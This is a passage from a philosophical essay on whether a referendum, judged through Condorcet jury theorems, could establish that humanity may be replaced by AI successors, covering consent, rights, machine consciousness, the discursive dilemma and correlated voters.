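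People may feel that the successors could continue the community. Finneron-Burns reports that Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom define "humanity" broadly enough to include new kinds of moral agents or intelligent life that originated on Earth. She disagrees, holding that humanity would have ended if machines replaced humans, even if the machines could do everything humans can. The rights view does not depend on who is correct, because the couple may not remove Ruth even though the child who would take her place is as human as she is.

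### Consent

People can give up many of their rights, so a willing humanity might be free to step aside. Consent is an act, such as saying yes or signing a form, that permits another person to do what would otherwise wrong you. A surgeon who knows that an operation would be good for a competent adult patient, and even that the patient would agree to it, still has to ask. If a million doctors voted unanimously for the operation, she would have excellent evidence that it was a good idea, but she still wouldn't have the patient's permission.

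A majority that correctly predicts that someone would benefit from replacement is in the same position as those doctors, because a correct prediction does not mean the person has consented. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, gives an example in which the person with the right to decide may not be the one who would decide best. A parent has the right to decide whether to discipline her child on a bus, and another passenger does not, even if we think the passenger would decide better.

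A yes vote might count as consent to give up the voter's own rights, if the ballot made that clear, but it could not give up anyone else's. Some supporters of democracy would say that everyone who takes part in a vote agrees to accept the result. That may be true in a club whose members knew the rules when they joined, but someone who never wanted the referendum and votes no to stop the replacement has hardly agreed to accept a yes result. Babies and people who didn't vote have not agreed to accept it either.

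Rost reports that some prominent researchers already regard developing superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity as an impermissible imposition. Taken literally, this requirement would let one person block a project that eight billion others want. If it applied to every public decision, no government could raise a tax or close a road. The rights view can avoid that result by requiring individual consent only where a decision would take away a fundamental right. One person's refusal would then protect that person from replacement, and others could still arrange their own succession if they could do so without replacing the person who refused. That probably wouldn't be possible with a project that would change who rules the whole planet.

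### Putting the rights to a vote

The epistemic democrat has a good reply. The rights view assumes that people have certain rights and that replacement would violate them, and people disagree about whether these claims are true. If a majority can find out whether the successors would be worth having, it is unclear why it could not also find out whether anyone has a right against replacement, and how far that right extends.

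Waldron's work makes this reply hard to dismiss. He imagines a society whose members are sincerely committed to rights but disagree in good faith about what rights people have. He stresses that there can be a truth about the matter even though they disagree. He argues that a rule letting the legislature's decisions stand unless they violate rights cannot settle anything, because people disagree about which decisions violate rights. They need a procedure that both sides can accept before they know who will win.

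Waldron mostly defends majority decision as the fairest way to settle disagreements about rights, but he also considers Condorcet's theorem. He notes that if courts relied on the theorem to justify deciding questions of rights by a majority of judges, they would face a similar argument for legislatures, which are much larger voting bodies. A philosopher who wants to keep rights against replacement off the ballot faces a similar problem, because somebody's judgment about those rights will prevail in practice, and the philosopher's is one fallible opinion among others.

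A vote can be evidence about rights. Suppose the ballot asked whether people have a right not to be replaced without their consent, and the voters were competent and independent. A large majority for "no" would then be a strong reason to think that there is no such right. If there is none, nobody has anything to waive, and the point about consent no longer applies. Defenders of rights can be wrong about this, like anyone else, so they can't insist that no vote could ever bear on the question.

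The rejoinder is that a vote can be evidence about a right without waiving it. If the majority concluded that people do have the right, a second vote could not remove it, because each person could waive only their own. If the majority mistakenly concluded that there is no such right, replacement would still wrong those who had not agreed to it, even if the mistake was reasonable. Dworkin makes a similar point about governments, which in practice have the last word on what rights people have. He argues that anyone who thinks this makes the government's view correct must believe that people have only the moral rights it chooses to grant, and so no moral rights at all.

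The reply shows that a majority's verdict on the worth of AI successors does not settle whether replacement would violate anyone's rights, and that an election result is not the same as each person's consent. But it cannot show that those rights exist, so it protects less than its defenders might hope.

A ballot on both issues could also give an awkward result. Suppose voters agree that humanity may be replaced only if this would make the world better and violate nobody's rights. They might split into three equal groups.

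| Voters | Would the world be better? | Are rights no obstacle? | May humanity be replaced? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Final third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In this example, two thirds of voters think replacement would make the world better, two thirds think rights are no obstacle, and two thirds think replacement is impermissible. The majority's three answers contradict each other, even though every voter is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group can either vote on the premises and accept what follows, or vote directly on the conclusion. Which method is more likely to give the right answer depends roughly on whether voters are better judges of the premises or of the conclusion. Here, voting on the premises would permit replacement, and voting on the conclusion would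 forbid it.

It also matters which mistake would be worse. Dworkin argues that a government only loses some efficiency if it recognises too broad a right, but inflicts a grave injustice if it recognises too narrow a one. Simple majority rule treats the two errors alike. If wrongly replacing humanity would be 99 times as bad as wrongly declining to, even someone who simply weighed the two risks should demand more than 99 per cent confidence that replacement violates no rights. In the simplest jury model, with voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, a lead of about 170 votes would raise a person's confidence from 10 per cent to that level. That lead is tiny for a referendum, so the higher standard makes little practical difference if the model is accurate. But if the voters share a bias, it is possible that no lead would be large enough.

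### Where Waldron's argument stops

Waldron himself limits what majorities may decide. In a footnote, he credits Dworkin with persuading him that the people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard. They may vote on a general rule, such as whether to draw straws or make the oldest person leave. A referendum on replacing the people now alive looks more like choosing who goes overboard than choosing a rule. The lifeboat will also sink unless someone leaves, whereas humanity can usually keep its place without sacrificing anyone.

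*Waldron on Democracy*, an extract on the conditions of majority rule, adds that nobody thinks "any old bunch of people" may impose a decision just by outnumbering those who oppose it. It lists free speech among those conditions, so a referendum held after developers had silenced their critics would lack standing even if every vote was counted.

Waldron also distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. Losing is not in itself tyranny, since the losers may be wrong about what rights anyone has. He worries most about cases where the two groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. Dissenters in a vote on replacement would have a similar complaint. Everybody's rights would be at stake, but if each yes-voter willingly gives up their own, the people who lose their rights against their will are exactly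 those who did not vote yes. Voters could also divide by age. If replacement would begin in forty years, elderly voters could approve it with little effect on their own lives, over the objections of younger people who would have to live through it.

### Asking each voter about their own interests

An epistemic democrat could try to get closer to consent by changing what voters judge. Each voter could answer the question "Would this be good for me?" instead of whether the successors would be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems for this kind of vote and traces them to work by Nicholas Miller in 1986 and by Christian List and Kai Spiekermann in 2016. Each voter has a separate question with its own correct answer, and the collectively correct option is the one that is good for most voters. Under assumptions broadly like Condorcet's, a majority vote in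 a large electorate can reliably identify that option.

Suppose replacement would be good for 60 per cent of voters and bad for the rest, and each voter judges their own case correctly 70 per cent of the time. Among all voters, 42 per cent would gain and correctly vote yes, while 12 per cent would lose but vote yes by mistake. The expected yes vote is 54 per cent, so a large electorate will almost certainly find the right answer. More generally, if a share g of voters would gain and everyone judges correctly with probability p, then

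expected share of yes votes = gp + (1 − g)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(g − ½)(p − ½)

This is above one half whenever both g and p are. The result can fail if losers recognise their interests more easily than gainers do. If the 60 per cent who would gain are right only 60 per cent of the time, while the 40 per cent who would lose are right 90 per cent of the time, the expected yes vote falls to 40 per cent and the majority will probably get it wrong.

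A majority vote also shows how many people would gain, but not how much. Suppose that under the successors, 60 of 100 voters would each gain one good year of life and the other 40 would each die thirty years early. By the theorem's standard, replacement is the correct choice because it is good for most of them, even though together they would gain 60 years and lose 1,200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this difficulty and describes an alternative in which the correct option is the one with the greatest total value for the voters, along with a theorem by Marcus Pivato that can be read as covering it. Using total value would prevent this mistake but would not protect rights, because if the 60 each gained twenty-one years, their gains would outweigh the 40 early deaths.

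Both methods would also fail to establish the successors' worth. A vote in which humans report only on their own interests leaves out how good the successors' lives would be for the successors. Giving existing AI systems a vote would change the correct answer as well as the vote count, because what is good for most voters depends on who the voters are. The vote would still not amount to consent, because someone can believe a change would be good for them and refuse it anyway.

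### A replacement that wrongs nobody

Humanity could also end without anyone killing, coercing or deceiving anybody. Knutsson observes that an individual's decision not to have children might be considered obviously permissible, though childlessness on the scale needed for extinction may be unrealistic. But suppose that over two centuries people freely had fewer and fewer children, machines cared for the last generations, and AI successors inherited a planet without people. No one would have violated the rights to life, self-government or parenthood.

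Finneron-Burns includes a decision to stop having children among the ways humanity could end. On her view, such an ending could be wrong because of the harm it did to people who actually lived, such as loneliness or despair among the last of them. If the successors prevented those harms, her theory would give little reason to object. Yet she says in her later paper that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Johann Frick, whose view Beard and Kaczmarek summarise, thinks extinction would be wrong because of what it would mean for humanity as a whole. These disagreements are about value, and pointing out that nobody's rights were violated does not resolve them.

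Governments would face the same disagreement long before the last generation. They could subsidise parents or stop, and spend public money on building successors or on something else. Such policies need not violate anyone's fundamental rights, so by Dworkin's own standard an overall benefit would justify them. People would have to judge what the successors were worth to know whether there was a benefit.

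## Whether worth is a fact that a vote could find

A benefit can justify public spending on successors only if it is real. A majority vote can help establish this only if the claim that these successors would be worth having is true or false before the vote, and voters have some way of finding out which.

### A standard fixed before the vote

Whether a group's decision is correct can depend on several kinds of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, where the correct answer depends on logic alone. When a panel predicts the global temperature in 2100, the correct answer also depends on empirical facts. When a parliament decides whether to spend more on health, the correct answer depends on normative facts too, meaning facts about what is good or what people ought to do. A vote on AI successors would resemble the parliament's,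 because their worth depends both on what they would be like and on what makes an existence good.

A jury theorem doesn't require moral realism, the view that moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Encyclopedia points out that a standard constructed by a society would serve just as well, provided that the society constructed it before the decision. For example, people invented the rules of chess, yet a crowd can still be wrong about whether a position is checkmate. Many people doubt, however, that there are any normative facts. If calling the successors worthy only expresses a taste, like calling coffee delicious, then a million such votes measure only a taste.

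Few societies have settled standards for the worth of machine minds. If people formed those standards during the referendum campaign, the vote would help create the answer it was supposed to find. But older, more general standards, such as the principle that suffering is bad whoever suffers, could still apply to the successors.

### Schamberger's dilemma

The choice of standard also affects whether voters can meet the theorem's other conditions. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that voters fail to meet these conditions on each of the main accounts of what makes a political decision correct. He is criticizing a book by Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who think any of three accounts would suffice: moral realism; conventionalism, on which a decision is correct if the community's prevailing values recommend it; and majoritarianism, on which a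 decision is correct if it is correct from the majority's point of view.

The first half of the dilemma concerns realism:

1. If moral realism is true, moral facts do not keep changing, and they do not differ from one society to another.
2. If voters met the conditions of the jury theorem, their majorities would nearly always find those facts.
3. Democracies would therefore agree with each other to a striking degree.
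4. They do not. Some parliaments legalise same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others refuse, and majorities change their minds from one election to the next.
5. So if realism is true, voters do not meet the conditions.

Schamberger writes mainly about legislators but thinks similar points apply to ordinary voters. He accepts that Western democracies agree on some important things, such as the abolition of slavery and freedom of religion. But he argues that they still dispute how far such rights extend, and that most of their decisions concern economic and social policy, where they differ widely.

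An epistemic democrat could make the weaker claim that democracies do better than other governments, and point out that dictatorships and theocracies differ among themselves even more. Schamberger answers that democracies still fall far short of the agreement that the theorem predicts. The weaker claim may well be true, but the theorem would not support it. Another defence is that young democracies are slowly converging on the truth, as the spread of same-sex marriage suggests. Schamberger doubts that this case is typical, since economic policy swings with changes of government, and adds that countries can converge on a mistake.

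Schamberger takes most seriously the objection that the right policy depends on a country's circumstances. A deeply religious country, for example, might be right to give its churches more money than a secular one should. He responds with a thought experiment in which British and American legislators exchange seats permanently, after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well. He expects the British to raise health care spending and cut the military budget in America, and the Americans to move British policy in the opposite direction. He calls this a conjecture, but it is believable. If he is right, much of the difference between the two countries' laws comes from their legislators' beliefs and values rather than from the countries' circumstances.

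No country has voted on whether AI successors would be worth having, so there is no record of disagreement between electorates. If several countries voted and disagreed, differences in their circumstances could explain the disagreement much less well than they can for church funding. Worth is an impartial matter, so whether the same beings living the same lives are worth having cannot depend on which country votes. By the earlier figures for Condorcet's theorem, two electorates of 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time would disagree in only about 4 per cent of cases. If twenty countries judged the same successors and split evenly, the theorem's conditions would almost certainly have failed in at least one of them.

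Such a split would not show which condition had failed, and Schamberger leaves this open. Suppose each country's newspapers and traditions mislead its whole electorate 30 per cent of the time, independently of other countries. Any two countries would then disagree 42 per cent of the time. Each would still be right 70 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of nine countries would be right about 90 per cent of the time. So disagreement between countries is a good reason to reject near-certainty about any one national vote, but each vote could still be useful evidence.

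The other half of the dilemma concerns conventionalism and majoritarianism. These accounts make it easier to be competent, because people can learn what their community values from opinion polls and social scientists. But many voters are not trying to report those values. Some follow their consciences, some vote for what they think is the national interest, and some legislators follow their party. Schamberger calls this the mixed-motivation problem, a label he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. He concludes that because voters are answering different questions, we cannot expect them to be both competent and sincere about what their community values.

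Suppose the successors would be worth having by a community's prevailing values, such as equal concern for every conscious being. Thirty per cent of voters try to report what those values imply, and 80 per cent of this group correctly vote yes. The other 70 per cent consult their own feelings about machines, and only 35 per cent of them vote yes. The total yes vote is 24 per cent plus 24.5 per cent, or 48.5 per cent, so a large electorate will almost certainly reject successors that are worth having by its own values. A clearly worded ballot could reduce this problem, but nobody can check what voters were thinking when they voted.

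Schamberger also objects that these accounts leave hardly any room for criticism. Anyone who accepts conventionalism must call another country's ban on same-sex marriage correct if it fits that country's values. This objection seems to me decisive for the worth of successors, even without the point about motives. Under conventionalism, a population of joyful minds would be worthless in one country and precious in another, and its worth would change with human opinion even if the minds' lives stayed the same. Conventionalism may work as an account of which policies suit a community, but not of how good the successors' existence would be, impartially considered.

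Schamberger invites defenders of epistemic democracy to propose a better account of correctness, and he does not claim to have refuted their view. They might say that the successors have worth if people would judge so after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. This standard does not depend on current opinion, so voters could aim at it by judging as well as they can. But if every society would reach the same conclusion after such reflection, disagreement between electorates counts against them just as it does under realism. If different societies would reach different conclusions, worth would again depend on who was asked.

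### Whether anyone can know that the successors are conscious

A majority vote may be unable to establish even an objective fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a truth as underdetermined when everything that influences the voters, including all the evidence, leaves it unsettled. A criminal jury faces this problem when the evidence is inconclusive.

Voters on AI successors may be in the same position with consciousness. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste salt or feel a pinch. Faggella pictures a flame passing from humanity to AI, and on that picture successors without consciousness would have let the flame go out. One of the two main camps in the dispute over machine consciousness holds that a system with the right functional organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. The other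 holds that consciousness needs the right biology, so a silicon copy would only simulate it. McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that both camps overestimate what the scientific evidence shows, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position.

As the Encyclopedia puts it, a group "cannot beat the facts" on which its members base their judgments. Suppose that McClelland is right, and imagine two populations of AI successors, one conscious and the other not, about which all the available evidence is the same. Because the evidence is the same, the majority will call each population conscious with the same probability, r. It will be right about the first with probability r and about the second with probability 1 − r, so its average accuracy over the pair is one half, however many people vote. If instead 70 out of every 100 populations that looked like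 this were conscious, the best any electorate could do would be to say "conscious" every time and be right 70 per cent of the time.

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that people will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before anyone knows whether such systems are conscious. He lists ten features that may be essential to consciousness, such as unity, self-knowledge and availability to memory and planning. An AI system that lacked an essential feature would not be conscious, but he argues that neither introspection nor near-future science can show which features are essential. He also notes that experts disagree widely. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few adjustments could make self-driving cars conscious, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth considers machine consciousness a very distant prospect, if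 it is possible at all.

*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that science will never settle the question, however good its measurements, because consciousness is a first-person matter that scientific methods are unsuited to explain. By contrast, *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a system that cannot report its own states and proposes to judge whether it is conscious from its structure and function instead of its behaviour. The leading method, according to *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (2026), is to look in AI systems for mechanisms that scientists have tentatively linked to consciousness in humans. But finding them is evidence of consciousness only if we assume that the right computations are enough for it, which the biological camp denies.

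*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by assessing the evidence separately under many theories of consciousness. Being made of biological neurons, for example, is strong evidence on some theories and nearly irrelevant on others. The paper urges caution about the resulting probabilities but maintains that people can assess the state of the evidence and track how it changes as AI systems develop. This seems a fair reply to anyone who says that the evidence is worthless. It does not remove the limit on what a vote can establish, because the probabilities still depend on how much trust each theory deserves, and the experts disagree about that.

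Organisers could avoid the problem by asking voters to assume that the successors are conscious and usually happy, and then to decide whether they would be worth having. Voters would not need to judge whether silicon can support consciousness as neurons do, and their verdict might be good evidence about what makes an existence valuable. But a yes would apply only to successors that fitted the description, and it might be impossible to tell whether a given AI system did. Alternatively, voters could estimate the probability that the successors would be conscious. A large group might do this well and correctly conclude that the evidence supports a probability of 40 per cent, but it would still not know whether the successors would be conscious.

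There may be no yes-or-no fact to find. One of Schwitzgebel's ten features is determinacy, which means that a being either has an experience or does not, with nothing in between. If determinacy is not essential to consciousness, some AI systems could be borderline cases of consciousness, as some men are borderline cases of baldness. Neither "conscious" nor "not conscious" would then be the correct answer, and a theorem about the probability of choosing the correct answer would not apply unless the ballot offered an intermediate option.

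### The discursive dilemma

Suppose voters do have some ability to judge these matters, and that AI successors are worth having exactly when they would be conscious (C) and their lives would go well if they were conscious (G). The earlier conflict between votes on worth and votes on rights can then arise within the question of worth.

| Voter | C: conscious? | G: lives go well if conscious? | Worth having? |
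| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the three accepts C and a majority accepts G, but only Ana accepts both. Pettit (2001) gives this problem its name in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* and traces it to legal scholars who had noticed it in courts with several judges. He imagines workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Most think the danger is serious and most think the protection would work, but most vote against buying it because few believe both.

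Pettit calls this a dilemma because a vote on the conclusion leaves the group with two beliefs that imply the opposite, while a vote on the premises commits it to a conclusion that two of its three members reject. He adds that a group can also keep its conclusion and revise one of the premises.

If there is a truth to be found, a majority vote can miss it as well as produce inconsistent results. Suppose that each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right about C and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of being right about G. If both claims are true, the chance that a voter accepts both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Only about 36 per cent will vote that the successors are worth having, so a large electorate will almost certainly reject them, even though its members are better than chance on both claims. Separate votes on C and G would each get about 60 per cent support, and the group would reach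 the right answer. Even with just 101 voters, the group would be right about 96 per cent of the time if it voted on the premises, compared with about 0.2 per cent if it voted on the conclusion.

A majority rejects the conclusion whatever the successors are like. About 36 per cent of voters accept both claims if both are true, 24 per cent if only one is true, and 16 per cent if neither is. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List compares this kind of procedure to a medical test that almost always gives the same result. The size of the yes vote does carry some information, and a rule that accepted the successors on 30 per cent of the vote would work in this example. However, choosing that threshold would require knowing in advance how competent the voters were.

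For a majority vote on the conclusion to recognise worthy successors reliably, each voter must have more than a 50 per cent chance of being right about both premises together. If p is the chance of being right about each one, p² must exceed ½, so p must exceed about 0.71. With k premises, the requirement is

pᵏ > ½, or p > (½)^(1/k)

Someone might require that the successors be conscious, happy, free and long-lasting. With these four premises, voters would need to be right about each one more than about 84 per cent of the time for a majority to be likely to accept all four when all four were true. Voters who were right 60 per cent of the time about each would accept all four only 13 per cent of the time. If they voted on each premise separately, they would need to be right only slightly more than half the time, however many premises there were.

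These figures hold only if a voter's judgments on different premises are independent. But someone who thinks carefully about consciousness may also think carefully about happiness. If the same 60 per cent of voters were right about both C and G, 60 per cent would accept the conclusion and the problem would disappear. With two premises and 60 per cent competence, a majority would accept worthy successors only if the correlation between being right about one premise and being right about the other exceeded about 0.58.

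The bias also reverses if any one of several conditions is enough to make the successors worth having. Suppose they would be worth having if they either enjoyed their lives or achieved great things, but they would do neither. Voters who are right 60 per cent of the time about each claim will reject both only 36 per cent of the time, so they will vote to accept the successors 64 per cent of the time. A vote on the conclusion therefore tends to reject worthy successors if worth has several necessary conditions, and to accept unworthy ones if it has several sufficient conditions. Philosophers disagree about which is the case.

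### Choosing between the procedures

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion, using the example of a university that gives a lecturer a permanent post only if she is good at both teaching and research. If the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons, voting on the premises is always at least as good. When a majority is right about both premises, a majority is right about each one. But a majority can be right about each premise without any majority being right about both, because different people can make up the two majorities.

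If reaching the right answer for the wrong reason also counts, voting on the conclusion is sometimes better than voting on the premises. It does best with small groups, less competent voters and premises that are unlikely to be true. Under those conditions the conclusion is usually false, and a voter can correctly reject it for a mistaken reason, for instance by wrongly denying that the successors would be conscious when the actual problem is that they would be miserable. Their later paper, *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), still mostly recommends voting on the premises.

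This advantage can be worth little. Suppose that each member of a panel of three is right 60 per cent of the time about each premise, and that C and G each have an independent 20 per cent chance of being true. Voting on the conclusion gives the right answer about 88 per cent of the time, and voting on the premises about 82 per cent. A procedure that always answered no would be right 96 per cent of the time, but it would never recognise a worthy successor. List objects to judging a procedure by its overall rate of correct answers for the same reason, since a test that always came back negative would score very well on a rare disease. He prefers to look separately at how often a procedure accepts true claims and how often it rejects false ones.

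The comparison changes in a referendum, because voting on the premises becomes almost perfectly reliable as the electorate grows. If C and G are each as likely to be true as not, a large electorate of the same voters would be right only about 75 per cent of the time by voting on the conclusion, since the majority would always vote no and both premises would be true in a quarter of cases. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalise the model of Bovens and Rabinowicz and also favour voting on the premises when the group wants to get its reasons right as well as its decision.

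List describes a different situation, in which voters can tell that something is wrong but not what. His example is a committee that must judge whether a space shuttle is safe. Each expert may be more likely than not to notice a fault, yet unlikely to identify the faulty part. Similarly, suppose that the successors' lives would have a serious defect, and that 60 per cent of voters sense this. A third of those voters blame a lack of freedom, a third boredom and a third loneliness. If the whole electorate voted on each of these separately, 80 per cent would find no fault each time, and the successors would pass every test. If it voted only on whether their lives would go well, a 60 per cent majority would correctly say no.

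Voting on premises also requires somebody to choose the premises, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that one third of voters think the successors would be conscious because of their software, one third think they would be conscious because they contain living neural tissue, and the rest think they would not be conscious. A vote on whether the successors would be conscious passes by two to one. If the group votes on the two reasons instead, each fails by two to one, and the group concludes that the successors would not be conscious. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this instability an open problem for the procedure.

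They also point out that voting on premises gives some voters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Ben thinks the successors would be conscious but miserable. Chloe rejects C, the premise that they would be conscious, so it passes only because Ben and Ana accept it. If Ben knows this, he can block the result by voting against C, even though he believes it. He would have no reason to misreport his view in a vote on the conclusion. His false vote could do harm beyond the referendum, because a public finding that AI systems are not conscious might affect how people treat the ones that already exist.

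For a large public vote, I would still ask separate questions about consciousness and quality of life, because the case for separating questions is strong when the conditions are few and clear. The question about quality of life should not be split further, so that voters who sense a defect don't have to say where it lies.

### How the ballot divides the answers

Even on a ballot with a single yes-or-no question, "no" often stands for several different answers joined by "or", and how many it covers depends on who drafted the ballot. This is David Estlund's disjunction problem. Because of it, requiring voters to have a competence of more than one half may be more demanding than it sounds, even though a coin would reach one half.

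A world in which AI successors replaced humanity could be better than a world with humanity still in it, worse, or about equally good. Suppose one ballot asks whether it would be better, and another asks whether it would be worse. Voting "no" on the first covers both "worse" and "equally good", while voting "no" on the second covers both "better" and "equally good". If voters know nothing and their opinions are spread evenly over the three possibilities, about a third will vote "yes" on each ballot. Whatever the truth is, a large electorate will therefore almost surely decide that the world would be neither better nor worse, which implies that it would be equally good.

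Even when voters know a little about the answer, the wording of the ballot can determine whether the majority is right. Suppose that the world would be better with the successors, and that each voter has a 40 per cent chance of thinking so, a 30 per cent chance of thinking it would be worse, and a 30 per cent chance of thinking it would be neither better nor worse. If the ballot asks whether the world would be better, 60 per cent of voters can be expected to say no, which is wrong. If it asks whether the world would be worse, 70 per cent can be expected to say no, which is right. The voters' beliefs are the same in both cases, but their competence, meaning their chance of answering correctly, is 40 per cent on the first ballot and 70 per cent on the second.

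The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related problem called incredible truths. A panel asked whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees will usually be right to say no, but if the true figure is 2.3 degrees, most members will probably get it wrong. Voters can therefore be right more than half the time overall but wrong more than half the time when the specific answer is true. If worth has several necessary conditions, "worth having" is the specific answer, because "not worth having" covers every way of failing to meet them.

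Plurality voting among all three answers would give the right result in this example, but "better" covers more than one possible answer. If the ballot divided it into "slightly better" and "far better", and the truth was "far better", that answer might get 25 per cent and "slightly better" 15 per cent. Both would then lose to the other two answers, which have 30 per cent each. A median grade is less affected by such splitting, because dividing a grade in two doesn't change the number of votes above and below it. The median would still be wrong in this example, because 60 per cent of voters would grade the successors' world "about equally good" or lower.

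## How independent voters' judgments would be

Condorcet's theorem may not apply even if the ballot is well drafted and ten million people fill it in alone, without telling anyone how they will vote. Voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

### Secret ballots and common causes

Two votes are causally independent if neither affects the other. The theorem requires statistical independence, which means that learning that one voter is right gives no clue about whether the other is. A secret ballot secures only causal independence. Two strangers in different cities might both watch the same film about a murderous computer in the week before the referendum. Neither can affect the other's vote, but if the film misled one, it probably misled the other too.

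The film is a common cause, a shared influence on many voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise or heat. These influences usually make voters right or wrong together. If one voter is right, that suggests the evidence was good, which makes others more likely to be right too. Voters who think for themselves can still be wrong together. For example, if a textbook has a misprint in a sum, thirty pupils who each work through it alone will all get it wrong.

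### Opinion leaders and correlated votes

In 1989 Boland, Proschan and Tong published a simple model of dependent votes, which Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, restates. An opinion leader, who does not vote, is right with probability p. Each voter follows the leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment, which is also right with probability p. The chance that a voter is right is then

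p + π(1 − p) if the leader is right

p(1 − π) if the leader is wrong

Averaged over both cases, each voter is still right with probability p, so following the leader makes no individual less accurate. It can, however, make the majority less accurate. If p is 60 per cent and voters follow the leader 10 per cent of the time, each is right 54 per cent of the time even when the leader is wrong, so a large electorate is still almost certain to be right. If they follow the leader 20 per cent of the time, that figure drops to 48 per cent, and a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong whenever the leader is. Ten million voters are then right 60 per cent of the time, as often as one voter. The threshold is π = 1 − 1/(2p), where π is the probability that a voter follows the leader. It is one sixth when p is 60 per cent and about 2 per cent when p is 51 per cent.

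Karge shows that the correlation between two voters in this model is π². The correlation is therefore only about 0.028 when the majority becomes no more accurate than a single voter.

Krishna Ladha came at the problem from the other side in 1992. He did not model where the dependence comes from, but showed that a majority still does better than the average voter if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. For a very large electorate, a sufficient condition is

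average correlation < ((p − ½)/p)²

This follows from a standard inequality about how often an average can be far from its expected value. With p at 60 per cent, the limit is again 0.028, so the opinion leader is the worst case, since no pattern of dependence with a lower average correlation could make a huge electorate as unreliable as one voter. With p at 51 per cent, the limit is 0.0004.

A leader can be a better judge than the followers. If the leader is right 90 per cent of the time, an electorate that defers to the leader will be right about 90 per cent of the time. That is far more often than any of its members could be alone, but no more often than the leader.

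### The tension between independence and competence

Voters whose ballots do not influence each other are still independent once we take all their common causes as given. For example, if we look only at referendums in which the film misled people, learning that one voter is wrong gives us no further reason to think that another is.

The theorem then requires voters to be right more than half the time in those circumstances, and when the evidence is misleading they probably are not. Voters are much more likely to be competent across all the questions they might face, with good evidence and bad, but considering all those questions brings the common causes back in, and independence fails. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. The two assumptions don't contradict each other, but in realistic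 decisions, a description of the circumstances that makes one believable nearly always makes the other unbelievable.

Their revised theorem keeps independence given the common causes and asks less of competence. Voters may sometimes be more likely wrong than right, provided that their chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. They must be at 55 per cent at least as often as at 45, for example. Larger groups are then more reliable than smaller ones, but as the group grows its accuracy approaches

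P(shared evidence favours the truth) + ½ P(shared evidence favours neither answer)

"Evidence" here covers every common cause. The result is below certainty unless the evidence never misleads.

Suppose the voters' shared evidence about some AI successors has a 0.8 probability of being good, in which case each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and a 0.2 probability of being misleading, in which case each is right 40 per cent of the time. Average competence is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The table compares this electorate with one whose voters have the same average competence but are fully independent.

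| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority, shared evidence | Chance of a correct majority, independent voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 101 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1,001 | 0.80 | 0.9999 |

With eleven voters, a majority is almost equally likely to be right whether the voters judge independently or share evidence. As more voters are added, that probability approaches 1 for independent voters but levels off at 0.8 for those who share evidence, because a large group of them is right only when that evidence is good.

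The correlation between votes behind this difference is only about 0.026. Competence is either 0.6 or 0.4, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0064. A single vote, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.2464. The correlation is the first variance divided by the second. If one voter is right, the chance that another is right rises from 56 per cent to about 57.

To see how many independent voters such an electorate is worth, let ρ be the correlation and n the number of voters. The variance of the share who are right is

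0.2464 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. The variance for n independent voters is 0.2464/n, so however many people vote, the share who are right is never more predictable than it would be among 1/ρ independent voters, or about 39 here. Thirty-nine independent voters who were each right 56 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 78 per cent of the time, close to the ceiling of 80 per cent.

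The match is only approximate because correlation alone does not fix the ceiling, which depends mostly on how often the common causes push voters' competence below one half. With average competence still at 56 per cent and correlation at 0.026, voters might be right 51 per cent of the time in most circumstances and about 69 per cent in the rest. A huge electorate would then be nearly infallible, because its voters are never worse than chance. But if voters with the same average and correlation are right 64 per cent of the time in half of all cases and 48 per cent in the other half, a huge electorate is right only half the time, which is worse than one voter picked at random. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition on competence rules out this last case, because competence is often 48 per cent and never 52.

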